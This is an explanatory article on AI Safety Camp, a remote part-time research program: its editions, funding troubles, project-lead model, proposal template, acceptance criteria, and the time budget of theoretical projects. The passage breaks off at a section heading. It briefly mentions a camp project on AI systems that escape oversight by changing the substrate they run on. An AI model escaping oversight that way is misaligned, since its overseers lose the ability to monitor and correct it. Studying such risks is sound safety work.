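# Theoretical and Conceptual Research Projects at AI Safety Camp

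## What AI Safety Camp is and how it became a remote program

AI Safety Camp is a part-time research program in which small teams work online for about three months on projects that aim to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Linda Linsefors, who was looking for people to do AI safety research with, started it in 2018 with Remmelt Ellen and a few other volunteers. The early camps lasted ten days and took place in person. The program moved online in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and has remained online since. Its 11th edition ended in April 2026.

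Each project has a lead, who proposes it, chooses a team and works on it with them. The organizers used the term "research lead" up to their call for the 10th edition. For the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp required every lead to work at least ten hours a week. In the announcement for 2023, it also asked team members for ten hours a week, including a weekly meeting, and for regular contact between meetings.

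Participants get modest benefits in return. A lead gets comments on the project plan, help with recruiting, and people to share the work. A team member gets a place on a concrete project and a way to find out whether safety research suits them before giving up a job or a degree. Stipends depend on the year's funding. Leads may mentor their teams but do not have to. When raising money for its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp described itself as part incubator for new collaborations among experienced people and part talent funnel for newcomers who learn by doing.

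### Three kinds of research project

The camp accepts almost any approach to making future AI "either reasonably safe or not built at all" (a phrase from the call for the 11th edition), so its projects have little in common beyond the format. The most useful way to sort the research projects is by what each team mainly produces.

A theoretical project produces definitions, theorems or models. One camp team wrote a paper on reinforcement learning (training a program by reward) in "Newcomblike" environments, where outcomes depend on how the program is disposed to act as well as on what it does, as if something could predict its choices. The team proved which patterns of behavior such a learner can settle into. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how idealized ones reason, choose and change, is one branch of theoretical work. The organizers listed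 it as a topic for the first camp.

A conceptual project mainly produces an argument, a framework or a distinction, rather than theorems or experiments. Chris Leong's project on "Wise AI Advisors" is a fair example. He started with the idea of training an advisor by having it imitate people, and ended up persuaded that he should argue for wise advisors in general, as a subfield of AI safety. This change of question was a large part of the result.

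An empirical project produces experimental results, usually on existing language models. For example, one camp team developed and tested "representation noising", a way of altering a model so that outsiders cannot easily retrain it for harmful purposes. Some projects are harder to classify. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, a camp post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports a survey of people and involved no experiment on a model, but it counts as empirical because its main product is data.

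The organizers divide projects differently, by attitude to AI development. AI Safety Camp advertised two streams for the 9th edition. Ellen ran "to not build uncontrollable AI", and Linsefors ran "everything else", which held most of the projects. The camp also includes campaigns and public communication alongside research. For example, it listed a project for the 11th edition to start a YouTube channel of short videos.

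### Ten days in person

Linsefors went to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017 hoping to find a "multiplayer solution" to her lack of colleagues. She left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try doing research together. Tom McGrath overheard her describing the idea and wanted to take it further. Later she met Ellen, and they set up a Facebook group for anyone interested, where Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson joined as organizers. They planned a main event for July 2018 and a small trial in April, in a twelve-person apartment on Gran Canaria. But 32 people applied, many of them strong candidates, so the organizers booked a whole hostel and ran the full event in April, three months earlier than planned. They accepted 25 people, of whom 21 came.

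According to Linsefors's later account, participants proposed topics before the camp, and the organizers formed five teams around the most popular ones. Each team then prepared online for about six weeks so that nobody had to spend the ten days of the camp reading. There were no teachers, though senior researchers commented on a few teams' proposals. The camp itself was mostly team research, with a day and a half off, presentations on the fourth day and at the end, and sessions in the middle where teams helped each other past obstacles. Some participants found those sessions surprisingly useful, but they took daylight hours away from research, so the organizers advised future camps to make them optional and hold them in the evening.

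Two difficulties at the first camp matter for what came later. First, the organizers had to decide whether to choose people and let them find topics, or choose topics and look for people who fit them. They tried to do everything at once, which meant accepting applicants on condition that they found a team. Second, it was hard to get advice from senior researchers, who answered slowly. By the time a team knew its topic, it was late to look for an advisor, but writing earlier meant contacting people whose specialty might turn out to be irrelevant. After a team of five split in two, the organizers also concluded that five people were too many for one topic and suggested a limit of four.

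Most of the original organizers were exhausted. Participants from the Gran Canaria camp took over and organized the second camp in Prague that October with the Czech effective altruism association. The third was planned for Blackpool, England, but took place in a hotel in Spain.

### The move online and the project-lead model

Because of the pandemic, the organizers hurriedly switched the 4th edition to remote work. Ellen later said he considered the 3rd and 4th editions the lowest in quality, because he was burned out during the 3rd and the 4th was improvised on a very small budget. Leong, who took part in 2020, remembered the 4th as immensely valuable because it let him argue about AI safety with knowledgeable people. Both views can be right, since an organizer judges an edition partly by what teams produced, while a newcomer may benefit most from the conversations.

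In the 6th edition, in early 2022, established mentors began proposing the projects. This addressed the earlier problem of late and scattered advice, but the program's size now depended on how many senior people had time to mentor, and other training programs were competing for the same people. By the 8th edition, in 2023, the organizers had moved to the present model, in which anyone with some research experience can propose a project and lead it if the organizers accept it after a round of feedback.

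The reasons were largely practical. Reviewing applications had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp, and reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills, while a lead usually can. The model also fixed the first camp's problem with the order of selection, since the topic now comes first and its owner picks the team. The drawback is a loss of seniority, because a lead may now be only a little more experienced than the team. The organizers rely on a written plan and the lead's own hours in the project to make up for this.

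The 7th edition came between the mentor year and the 2023 edition. In their list of funded work, the organizers credit it with one project, "AGI Inherent Non-Safety", about the claim that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) cannot be made safe. Ellen holds that view, and the stream for restricting AI development developed around it.

| Edition | When | Form | Particulars |
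|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | April 2018 | Ten days, Gran Canaria | 21 participants, five teams, participants' own ideas |
| 2nd | October 2018 | Ten days, Prague | Run by people from the first camp |
| 3rd | 2019 | In person, Spain | Ellen's "burned out" edition |
| 4th | 2020 | Remote at short notice | COVID-19 |
| 5th | 2021 | Remote | |
| 6th | Early 2022 | Remote | Projects from established mentors |
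| 7th | Between the 6th and 8th | Remote | "AGI Inherent Non-Safety" |
| 8th | 2023 | Remote | Project-lead model in place |
| 9th | January to April 2024 | Remote | 159 participants, two staff |
| 10th | January to April 2025 | Remote | 405 applications, 32 projects |
| 11th | January to April 2026 | Remote | 27 public projects |

### Size

Over the first eight editions, the organizers counted 74 teams and 251 participants, an average of about 31 people per edition and between three and four per team. The 9th edition alone had 159 participants, and AI Safety Camp noted that it also had the smallest staff so far, Linsefors and Ellen. Two people could run it because a remote program had no venue to find or travel to pay for, and because the leads took over most of the recruiting. Individual feedback on every proposal is harder to scale, and the organizers called it the biggest bottleneck in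 their system.

Demand also rose. Team applications stayed between 219 and 229 a year from 2022 to 2024, then reached 405 for the 10th edition. (The organizers put the rise at 65 percent, which implies a final count for 2024 nearer 245.) For the 11th edition, Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher who had become an organizer for the 10th, evaluated 31 research proposals and accepted 19, according to AI Safety Camp. Ellen's group of projects to stop or pause AI development doubled to ten. Together these make 29 projects, but AI Safety Camp's home page listed 27 public projects, so two either dropped out or stayed off the public list.

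### Money

The first camp cost €11,572, about €550 per attendee, not counting some items the organizers paid for themselves. Four donors covered it, among them the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its work on agent foundations. In 2021, two funders gave the camp a total of $120,000, including $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on catastrophic risks.

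FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed a good deal of AI safety work, collapsed in November 2022. The camp had received grants that came from FTX, and the organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it to the bankruptcy administrators. A confirmed grant for 2023 also fell through, so they could not promise stipends for the 8th edition. In June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff. Their operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run the 9th edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, but they could spend it only on stipends, not on paying anyone to run the program.

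While the 9th edition was under way, the organizers asked the public for money to run a 10th, and proposed two versions. The budget version would cost $58,000, with two organizers paid $7,000 a month each for four months and $2,000 for software. They would start the program, then leave the teams largely to themselves, and would have no time to evaluate the edition afterwards. The normal version would cost $313,000, with three organizers for six months and $185,000 for stipends. Most of the difference is money for participants, though a struggling team would notice the extra staff time more.

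For the 10th edition, the organizers raised $65,500 on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual proposals, after asking its staff for two more weeks to avoid a cancellation. They raised another $37,500 elsewhere. Stipends are $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member, or about $8 an hour for a member who works ten hours a week for three months. Leads are paid first, then members in low-income countries, then everyone else, and in the 10th edition there was no money for the last group. The organizers argue that stipends help people stay committed and spare young researchers a side job, and Leong wrote that his made it easier to concentrate. Tristan Williams, who led a project in the 9th edition, thought people could reasonably question stipends but not paying the organizers.

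Since then each edition has depended on a similar appeal. For the 11th, the organizers said $15,000 would let them support ten projects without a full program, $40,000 would pay for an edition of 25 projects, and $300,000 would cover 40 projects with stipends. They had no stipend money when they invited project leads. Later the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations up to $110,000, with part of the match meant for low-income participants.

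People disagree about why larger funders hold back. An evaluator who had looked at the camp for two of them told the organizers that most of the projects they had found leads for did not interest him much. The organizers say that Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder in the field, had no grant program that fitted them, since they are not attached to a university and do not try to pick out exceptional young people. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave a small amount and said he could not tell whether the camp had declined or was simply bad at fundraising. Ellen blames instability and cites the 3rd and 4th editions as examples of what happens when the camp has little money. Those editions are weak evidence, since one coincided with his burnout and the other with a pandemic, but organizers who learn each year whether they have a salary probably cannot plan much beyond the next edition.

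### A 12th edition

Linsefors stepped back after the 10th edition and returned to research, leaving Kralisch in charge of research projects and Ellen in charge of projects to stop or pause AI. Kralisch and Ellen are also the contacts for the next round. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for $90,000 on Manifund, with a minimum of $20,000 and a deadline of March 6, 2026. The campaign had raised nothing by late January, but at least one donor, a participant in the 11th edition, contributed afterwards. AI Safety Camp put the basic cost of the 12th edition at $126,000, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. It also said it planned to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously.

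A 12th edition in early 2027 under Kralisch and Ellen looks likely, though the evidence comes from outside the camp. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory of training programs updated on November 4, lists team applications as open from November 13 to 29. It does not number the edition or name its organizers, but the dates match the camp's usual calendar, in which teams form by December and start work in mid-January.

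## How a theoretical project is proposed and accepted

Preparing a project takes almost four months. For the 10th edition, AI Safety Camp gave leads until September 22, 2024 to apply and until October 20 to submit a refined proposal. It published the accepted proposals on October 25, took applications from team members until November 17, and gave leads until December 22 to choose their teams. The teams met at an opening weekend on January 11 and 12, 2025, then worked from January 13 to April 25.

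A lead can apply with a rough draft and refine it before a second deadline. The organizers judge only the refined version, so the weeks between the two deadlines matter most. One organizer, whose ideas are closest to the lead's, comments on the draft and works on it with them. The organizers also ask earlier leads and a few trusted people for comments. Everyone who applies on time gets at least one individual call. This stage lasted four weeks in the 10th edition of AI Safety Camp and three in the 11th, when the deadlines were September 28 and October 19.

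After publication, the leads do most of the work. They write questions specific to their project, read the answers and interview promising applicants. In the 9th edition, the organizers helped only when a project received an overwhelming number of applications. Applicants may apply to as many projects as they like but can join only one team, because people who joined two usually ran out of time and dropped out of one. The 10th edition received 405 applications, about 13 per project, though popular projects presumably got far more and others far fewer.

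A published project may not run. In its 9th edition, AI Safety Camp opened 29 projects to applicants, and the organizers later counted 26 with participants. In the 10th, it listed two campaign projects that still needed someone to lead them.

### Who can lead

A research lead needs some experience, but not much. AI Safety Camp accepts a year of a PhD, an internship with an AI safety organization, or an earlier training program such as the camp itself or MATS (a full-time program in which established researchers mentor newcomers). Other research experience can also count. For the 11th edition, the camp added a separate rule that leads of projects to stop harmful AI development must already have overseen work of the same kind or have a solid plan for recruiting people who have.

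Leads can propose someone else's idea, as long as they understand it, know why it is worth working on, and cite whoever had it first. This suits theory well, since a newcomer is more likely to extend an existing framework than to invent one. For example, Matthias Mayer's project in the 10th edition built on Scott Garrabrant's "finite factored sets", a way of reasoning about cause and effect.

Because its bar is low, AI Safety Camp accepts people whom other programs would probably reject. Tristan Williams wrote on the camp's fundraising page that he likely lacked the experience to lead a project at SPAR, a comparable program, and that the camp had judged him largely on his idea.

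### The proposal template

Leads fill in a template. AI Safety Camp tells them to write for a potential applicant, because the final version goes on the camp's website. They begin with a summary of 50 to 200 words. The main part covers:

- the theory of change, meaning the chain of steps by which success would reduce the risk from AI
- what has to be true of advanced AI, or of society, for that chain to hold
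- the steps of the plan, especially the first, and a backup plan
- the scope, with a most ambitious and a least ambitious version

Leads then say what the team will produce by the end, how the project could make the world worse, and who influenced the proposal. They also give the team size (normally three to five people, including the lead), their own background and weekly hours, and the skills they are looking for.

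The template comes with four accepted proposals from the 9th edition as examples. One is for legal work against AI "data laundering", and the other three are for empirical studies of language models. Someone leading a theoretical project therefore has no similar example to follow, and several of the questions are harder for them to answer than for someone leading an empirical one.

The theory of change is probably the hardest part of a theoretical proposal to write. Someone who builds a test for a bad behavior in language models can name the behavior and the people who would use the test. It is harder to justify proving a theorem about idealized agents, because the lead has to claim three things outside their control: that the theorem will hold, at least roughly, for systems nobody has built yet, that the builders will know about it, and that it will be ready in time. The question about assumptions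 helps, because the lead can write "if advanced AI comes to resemble the agents in this model" and argue from there.

A theoretical project is harder to plan than a benchmark, whose steps a team can more or less list in advance. A team looking for a theorem usually knows its first step, such as working through a small example, but the second depends on what the example shows. A backup plan is also harder to write because, unlike a failed experiment, which still produces data, a failed proof may produce nothing unless the team finds a counterexample or can explain why the approach does not work.

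Leads can make a project's scope manageable by cutting it, and the organizers advise those with very ambitious projects to pick out a smaller sub-goal. Johannes Mayer began his summary for the 10th edition with "Save the world by understanding intelligence", then narrowed this to the question of how to model a world so that useful structure can emerge from it. Leads of conceptual projects can usually name an output because it is a piece of writing. Will Petillo, for example, called his project "Write Blogpost on Simulator Theory". Leads of theoretical projects can also promise a write-up, but they cannot guarantee a result that would make it worth reading.

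Downside risk is easier for most theorists to address. AI Safety Camp calls faster progress in AI capabilities the most common risk, and rejects projects that it expects to advance capabilities more than safety. Most work on idealized agents is too far from practice to advance either quickly. Mayer's project is a partial exception, because finding explicit algorithms for intelligence would greatly advance capabilities.

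The template defines downside risk narrowly. A project has none if its worst realistic outcome is that nothing happens, so three months of a newcomer's time spent on a hopeless theory would not count as a downside.

### The acceptance rule

The organizers judge the refined proposal on its theory of change, its plan (including whether a remote team could carry it out in three months), its downside risk, and the lead's skills, commitment and available time.

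Linda Linsefors, who ran the larger of the two streams in the 9th edition, said she accepted any project that had a reasonable plan, a theory of change that held under some reasonable and self-consistent set of assumptions, and a downside that was not too large. The theory of change was her only strict filter, and she discussed it with every lead in her stream.

She deliberately did not choose between research directions, because she had tried many approaches, changed her mind often, and ended up unsure which perspective was right. She also thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution to alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). If so, she argued, the only way to explore is to let people follow their own ideas.

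An organizer does not have to believe a project's assumptions, only to find them reasonable and consistent with each other, so projects that contradict each other can both be accepted. In the 10th edition, Remmelt Ellen led a project to prove that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot be contained, while Abram Demski, an agent-foundations researcher, led one on the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI system. It is hard to see how both projects could be right about the prospects for safe AI.

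Such a rule helps theoretical work, because people who dismiss it usually reject its assumptions. Linsefors's successors have kept the principle. In its appeal for the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp said it might accept proposals that the organizers did not consider a priority if the leads used the feedback and put time into guiding their teams.

According to AI Safety Camp, the organizers of the 9th edition rejected a third of the proposals to restrict AI and a fifth of the rest. They accepted 4 and 25 projects respectively, which implies roughly 6 and 31 proposals. They listed "not being selective enough" among the program's risks and explained that, as volunteers, they had to settle for good enough. Two years later Robert Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 research proposals, so 39 percent did not get in, about twice the earlier share. Getting in clearly became harder, but this does not prove that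 the standard rose, because the organizers had changed and the proposals may have too.

### Why feedback is the bottleneck

The organizers delegate recruiting but give feedback on proposals themselves. Each new proposal gives the same two or three people another document to read, another call to hold and another revision to review within the same few weeks. If Kralisch spoke to the author of each of the 31 proposals between the two deadlines for the 11th edition, he held about two calls per working day, in addition to reading any revisions.

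It is also hard to find more people who can do this work. Linsefors wrote that her role required organizing skill and knowledge of AI safety, that most people with both were busy, and that a newcomer would need more hours at first. When she left, AI Safety Camp said it was missing "someone like Linda" and wanted a third organizer, partly to have more time to get applicants to examine their core assumptions.

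Who gives the feedback matters more for theory than for other projects. An empirical proposal usually starts from published results, and a competent engineer can see whether the experiment is feasible. With a theoretical proposal, there may be nothing to check except the argument. A reader without the relevant background can check that the lead has filled in every heading, but not whether a definition captures what the lead wants, whether someone has already proved the conjecture, or whether the first step is a research program in itself.

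Linsefors was well placed to do this. She has a PhD in physics, interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied agent foundations on her own, and coauthored the camp's paper on Newcomblike environments. AI Safety Camp also reported on a fundraising page that several researchers, including some at MIRI, had remarked on how fast she picked up new theoretical arguments. The claim deserves some discount because of its source, but it is consistent with the rest of her record.

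Kralisch, who took over the conceptual and technical projects, has a similar background. He has worked on agent foundations, simulator theory (a view of language models as simulators of many characters) and AI designs that are easier to interpret. Linsefors vouched for him and agreed to stay on as an adviser. The camp therefore still had an organizer who could read theoretical proposals after she left, but it no longer had a second one who might catch what the first missed.

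### How many projects are theoretical

The table groups the accepted projects of the 9th, 10th and 11th editions by the main product each lead promised, following the rule set out earlier for theoretical, conceptual and empirical projects. Tools and software for working with AI models count as empirical. Events for the field are grouped with policy and campaigning because no other category fits better. The grouping is based on project titles in AI Safety Camp's list for the 9th edition and on project summaries for the 10th and 11th.

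| Edition | Projects | Theoretical | Conceptual | Empirical | Policy and campaigning | Unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th (2024) | 29 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 10th (2025) | 32 | 5 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 11th (2026) | 27 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 88 | 10 | 9 | 45 | 23 | 1 |

Jeanice Koorndijk's project is the only one left unsorted, because no description was available. The table does not cover the 8th edition. AI Safety Camp reported that at least one team in that edition did theoretical work, on the foundations of "soft optimization" (limiting how hard a system pursues its goal). At least one other team worked on policy, specifically rules for high-risk AI.

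About half of the projects were empirical. Theoretical and conceptual projects together made up a little over a fifth, and their combined share stayed between 19 and 25 percent in all three editions. The split between theoretical and conceptual projects is much less certain.

Only four of the ten projects counted as theoretical are clear cases: one in the 9th edition on whether sufficient optimization implies agent structure, and Ellen's, Demski's and Matthias Mayer's in the 10th. Johannes Mayer led a project in each of those editions to design algorithms of intelligence, but his teams may have produced mostly code. Jobst Heitzig's project in the 11th, on agents that increase human power without maximizing it, combines a mathematical design with software, and "SatisfIA" in the 9th is similarly hard to classify. "Discovering agents in raw bytestreams", also in the 9th, may be an experiment.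 The remaining project, a proposal to train AI systems on feedback from a new kind of information market, might be conceptual.

Under a looser definition, four other projects could count as theoretical. Joel Christoph simulated a market in permits for large training runs, and Petillo planned a systems model of the routes to a treaty pausing AI. Both count here as policy because their audience was regulators and campaigners. Matt Farr's project on AI systems that escape oversight by changing the "substrate" they run on aimed at formalization but started from a conceptual position paper. Sahil's "High actuation spaces" appeared among the agent-foundations projects in the 9th edition but counts here as conceptual. The total is between 4 and 14, depending on how one classifies these cases.

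Other classifications are also debatable, though they affect the theoretical category less. Chris Leong first proposed his project on wise AI advisors as a way of training models, but it counts as conceptual because of what it became. "Autostructures", in the 10th and 11th editions, produces interface designs, but its main purpose is to argue for a way of thinking about AI. "Policy-based access to powerful models" in the 9th may have been a technical project despite its title. Benjamin Kolb's project on soft optimization in the 10th began from a theoretical idea, but counts as empirical because he mainly planned to implement it in deep reinforcement learning.

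The number of theoretical projects fell from five in the 10th edition to one in the 11th, though it is doubtful whether two of the five count as theoretical. The drop coincided with Linsefors's departure, but it is unclear whether the two are connected, because the list of accepted projects doesn't show whether Kralisch rejected theoretical proposals or fewer theorists applied. Kralisch's own background makes the first explanation less likely.

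### The argument over filtering

The most damaging criticism came from an evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, because it determined whether the camp got a grant. He assessed the leads and their teams for the 2023 edition directly and was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few, so he recommended against a grant. He thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp, but he believed the leads had since become much weaker, so the success of earlier editions was no longer a guide. He also thought the quality of the leads mattered more now that the camp depended on them.

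His view carries weight because he had seen the applications and had no obvious reason to be harsh. But he was judging people and plans before the work began, and he relied on his own sense of which directions are promising, the kind of judgment Linsefors wanted to keep out of the selection. An alumnus of the 6th edition who later worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, looked briefly at the projects of the 9th and found them no worse on average than those of his own year. This surprised him because established mentors had proposed the earlier projects. Neither man published assessments of individual projects, so an outsider cannot tell who is right.

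The same evaluator later objected to Ellen's role. He found Ellen's arguments that nobody can control AGI incomprehensible, and said he had heard several people hesitate to join the camp because of Ellen. Ellen protested that the evaluator gave no specific reasons for his verdict. Linsefors answered that each organizer accepted projects independently, that Ellen had so far accepted none that she would have rejected, and that the leads ran their projects with very little involvement from the organizers. Applications rose for the 10th edition, which suggests that newcomers in general were not put off. Better-informed people may still have stayed away, and most strong theoretical leads would come from that group.

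Another critic asked why Ellen kept posting arguments that other readers had dismissed. He found this especially worrying because the camp focused on philosophical and conceptual projects, and researchers have historically struggled to choose useful directions in alignment without empirical grounding. The alumnus of the 6th edition answered that Ellen had posted such things during his year too, but the program had still been fantastic. The critic was wrong about the focus, at least from the 9th edition on, when empirical projects outnumbered theoretical and conceptual ones by more than two to one. But his concern about choosing a direction still applies to the fifth of projects that are theoretical or conceptual. A team can check whether a proof is valid, but it won't find out within the three months whether the theorem matters, and a conceptual project often has no proof to check. Linsefors's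 case for trying everything is a reason to run such projects anyway, but it doesn't help a newcomer choose one.

Leong, who had donated to the camp, wanted it to require a strong theory of impact for every project. He thought the organizers expected too much of participants by leaving them, as adults, to decide which directions were worth pursuing, because most of them are new to the field. He argued that the requirement would teach participants to think about impact, and that researchers who can do that are much more valuable. Linsefors replied that the camp already required a theory of impact that made sense, and that this was one of its main criteria.

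Leong asked for a strong theory of impact, while Linsefors described one that holds together under some assumptions, so they were not quite disagreeing about the same thing. A proposal on idealized agents can easily meet her standard without meeting his.

Linsefors's other defense was that leads must publish enough information for applicants to decide for themselves. She reported that one participant in a recent edition regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere, and that alumni regularly told her how useful the camp had been. This defense is reasonable for the program as a whole but works less well for theoretical projects. Applicants can tell from a proposal whether they would enjoy three months of probability theory, but they may not yet have the experience to judge whether the results would be relevant to real AI systems, since they are joining the camp to get it.

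The organizers have since moved somewhat closer to Leong's view. For the 12th edition, they plan to examine research assumptions more rigorously, and they want participants to "develop stronger research intuitions" as well as learn by doing. Closer examination is more work for whoever gives the feedback, and the camp would hire another organizer only if it raised more than $126,000.

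## What ten hours a week for three months allows

A team member who works ten hours a week for 12 weeks contributes 120 hours. A team of five, the upper end of the normal size, works 600 hours, which is 15 forty-hour weeks of one person's work. A team of three works 360 hours, or nine weeks' worth.

Actual editions have run a little longer than three months. AI Safety Camp scheduled project work for the 11th edition from January 12 to April 19, 2026, which is 14 weeks, or 140 hours at ten hours a week. For the 9th edition, it asked for at least five hours a week over 15 weeks, including the weekly meeting and messages between meetings. A member who did the minimum worked 75 hours, and five such members contributed a little over nine person-weeks. Leads could favor applicants with more time, and presumably many did.

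For comparison, LASR Labs runs a 13-week program in which full-time teams of three or four people write an AI safety paper. At forty hours a week, each team has 39 to 52 person-weeks of work, roughly three times as many as a camp team of five.

### What is left for research

Each person's 120 hours over 12 weeks also have to cover work other than research. The figures below are assumptions about a typical team. Each person spends 1.5 hours a week in team meetings (18 hours) and half an hour a week on messages and scheduling (6 hours). They also spend 15 hours reading the proposal and the closest papers, and 15 hours on the final talk and write-up. That leaves 66 hours each, so a team of five has 330 hours for research, or 8.25 person-weeks of 40 hours.

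A theoretical project may lose more time because newcomers often don't know the mathematics. Suppose the lead knows it and the other four members have to learn it during the camp. The table shows how much time would remain after different amounts of learning, which are also assumptions.

| Hours each of the four spends learning | Research hours left per learner | Research hours left for the team | Person-weeks |
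|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 330 | 8.25 |
| 20 | 46 | 250 | 6.25 |
| 40 | 26 | 170 | 4.25 |
| 60 | 6 | 90 | 2.25 |

Forty hours would cover a few chapters of a textbook, since a one-semester university course usually takes a student more than a hundred. At sixty hours the lead does 66 of the team's 90 hours of research, so the project is close to solo work.

If these assumptions are roughly right, the lead of a theoretical project gains more from choosing people who already know the subject than from choosing more people. Three people who know the mathematics have 198 research hours, which is more than five people have if four of them first need forty hours each to learn it. The table doesn't include the time the lead spends teaching, which would come out of the 66 hours of the one person who could start at once.

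The calculation is too harsh in other ways. Working through a proof together in a meeting is research, and newcomers join partly to learn mathematics. Some people also work well beyond the minimum. Outsiders usually can't tell how much a team worked, and people later disputed how many person-weeks one soft-optimization team had worked.

### What participants wanted from the camp

How much the shortage of hours matters depends on what the camp is for. Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed participants and mentors in early 2022 and wrote up his impressions that May in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. He did not say how many people he spoke to, and he reached no organizers. He also interviewed no one from the edition then under way, the first in which mentors proposed the projects, so his findings describe earlier camps, where teams chose their own topics.

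Before the interviews, Steiner thought of the camp as 35 percent signaling (showing future employers and collaborators what one can do), 25 percent research output and 15 percent learning. Afterwards he put testing fit (finding out whether one wants to do this kind of work) first at 35 percent, followed by signaling at 30 percent and research output at 15 percent. He left the rest unassigned. The percentages are his impressions and were not calculated from the interview answers.

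Everyone Steiner asked acknowledged that the camp was short, that they could have been more ambitious, and that they just wanted to produce something they were proud of. They often found what they learned about themselves more valuable than what they learned about AI. Some found that alignment research was not for them, which he counted as a success. Several came away excited about ideas that had little to do with their project. He pointed out that participants were already getting more involved in the field, so it was hard to tell how much of this the camp had caused.

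Ellen replied that the percentages matched his own impressions of the first five editions, although he found it hard to give networking a separate share. Linsefors came across the post later and said it fitted her view very well. Agreement between an outsider and two organizers makes the ranking fairly credible, even though none of them had measured anything. (Later surveys did ask alumni about their careers.)

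By these priorities, 15 person-weeks are probably enough, since someone can find out in three months of evenings whether they like proving theorems. The lack of time mainly affects the project lead, who usually wants the theorem proved.

Mentors mattered less than Steiner had expected. Most put in few hours, so the teams made the decisions, and a mentor was "an occasional shoulder angel plus useful proofreader" for the final report. This finding predates the project-lead model. If anything it supports that model, since it suggests that people get little from an expert who rarely turns up, and a lead is a working member of the team. Theory may be a partial exception, because a specialist who spots a false or already proven conjecture early could save most of the team's 8.25 person-weeks.

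The interviewees also did not mind working remotely and tended to think they would prefer it, though they had not tried both formats. Steiner considered this a strong point in favor of remote projects, which cost less and are easier to organize. He acknowledged that the preference might be specific to machine-learning projects, but thought all kinds of projects should try working over Discord (a chat service) and Google Docs. After reading the post, Ellen instead wondered whether the virtual edition might especially suit remote engineering teams, while group conceptual research might go better at a physical retreat, with spontaneous conversations and scribbles on a flip chart.

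### The argument about fixed length

Steiner thought the camp's fixed length, rather than its shortness, put theory at a disadvantage. A short camp forces teams to choose easier projects, but many subfields have those. A fixed length also pushes teams toward projects whose duration and outcome they can predict, which he thought favored engineering-like work and discouraged the "flailing around" that conceptual work involves. He thought this kind of difference explained why the camp ran many machine-learning projects and why Adam Shimi, a camp alumnus, had room to start Refine, a program for conceptual research. He also doubted that closer supervision would help much, since mentors' ideas may take an equally uncertain time to work out.

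The argument holds only if the time needed for theoretical work is harder to predict than for other research, the end date constrains teams, and teams cannot just continue after it.

Steiner gave no data on completion times, and good data would be hard to get because few researchers record when they start thinking about a problem. For open problems, the assumption is very plausible. A proof may take an afternoon or, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, more than three centuries. The assumption is less plausible for routine theoretical work, such as extending a known theorem to a slightly different setting, working through an example or comparing existing definitions. Many empirical projects, meanwhile, depend on software, which often takes longer than planned.

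A simple model shows what unpredictability does to a team with a fixed budget. Let *T* be the person-weeks available and *m* the median time a project of some kind takes. Let *s* be its spread, defined so that about two thirds of such projects take between *m*/*s* and *m* × *s*. If the logarithm of the duration follows a normal distribution, the chance of finishing in time is

Φ( ln(*T*/*m*) / ln *s* ),

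where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose *T* is 15 and the median project takes 10 person-weeks. A predictable project with a spread of 1.5 then finishes in time with a probability of 84 percent, and an unpredictable one with a spread of 4 does so with a probability of 62 percent. This is the effect Steiner described. But if the median project takes 30 person-weeks, the predictable one has a 4 percent chance and the unpredictable one a 31 percent chance.

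These medians and spreads are invented, but the reversal does not depend on the exact numbers. Low variance helps when the typical project fits into the camp and hurts when it does not. An organizer with thirty teams could therefore welcome a few leads with oversized theoretical problems, since some would get lucky. Someone who joins a single team and wants a result to be proud of, as Steiner's interviewees described themselves, would be wise to choose the safe project. So his conclusion holds for participants, but it is less clear that it holds for the program as a whole.

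The end date constrains teams mostly through their own expectations. In its proposal template, AI Safety Camp tells leads that projects "have a beginning and an end". In the 11th edition, the final presentations came within about a week of the last working day, but nobody grades the result. Ellen said the early organizers considered evaluating participants so that they could recommend the best to senior researchers, but decided against it because it could damage the collaborative culture. Steiner also thought public grades would cause more trouble than they were worth. A team without a theorem can give a talk about what it tried, and is worse off only if its members wanted something to show an employer. Many of them probably do feel that pressure, since Steiner put signaling at 30 percent of the camp's purpose.

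The assumption that teams have to stop is the weakest of the three. AI Safety Camp encourages teams that work well together to continue for as long as they like, and after the 2023 edition it reported that most of its 14 teams were continuing. That report reflected what teams were doing or intended at the end of the program, and some may have stopped soon afterwards. Leads can also return with the same agenda. In its appeal for the 12th edition, the camp said that longer-term funding would be especially valuable for research agendas it hosts repeatedly.

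The option to continue does not remove the pressure when a lead chooses a problem, which is when it matters most. The organizers advise people not to commit to anything beyond the official end, so a lead writing a proposal in October cannot count on having a team in May. A lead who comes back the next year may have to start with new people, and if four of them need forty hours each to learn the background, that takes another 160 hours. Steiner imagined a continuum between the camp and a research lab, and noted that it would be much easier to match the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the length of projects than on how strictly it selects people.

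### What speaks for slow, part-time theory

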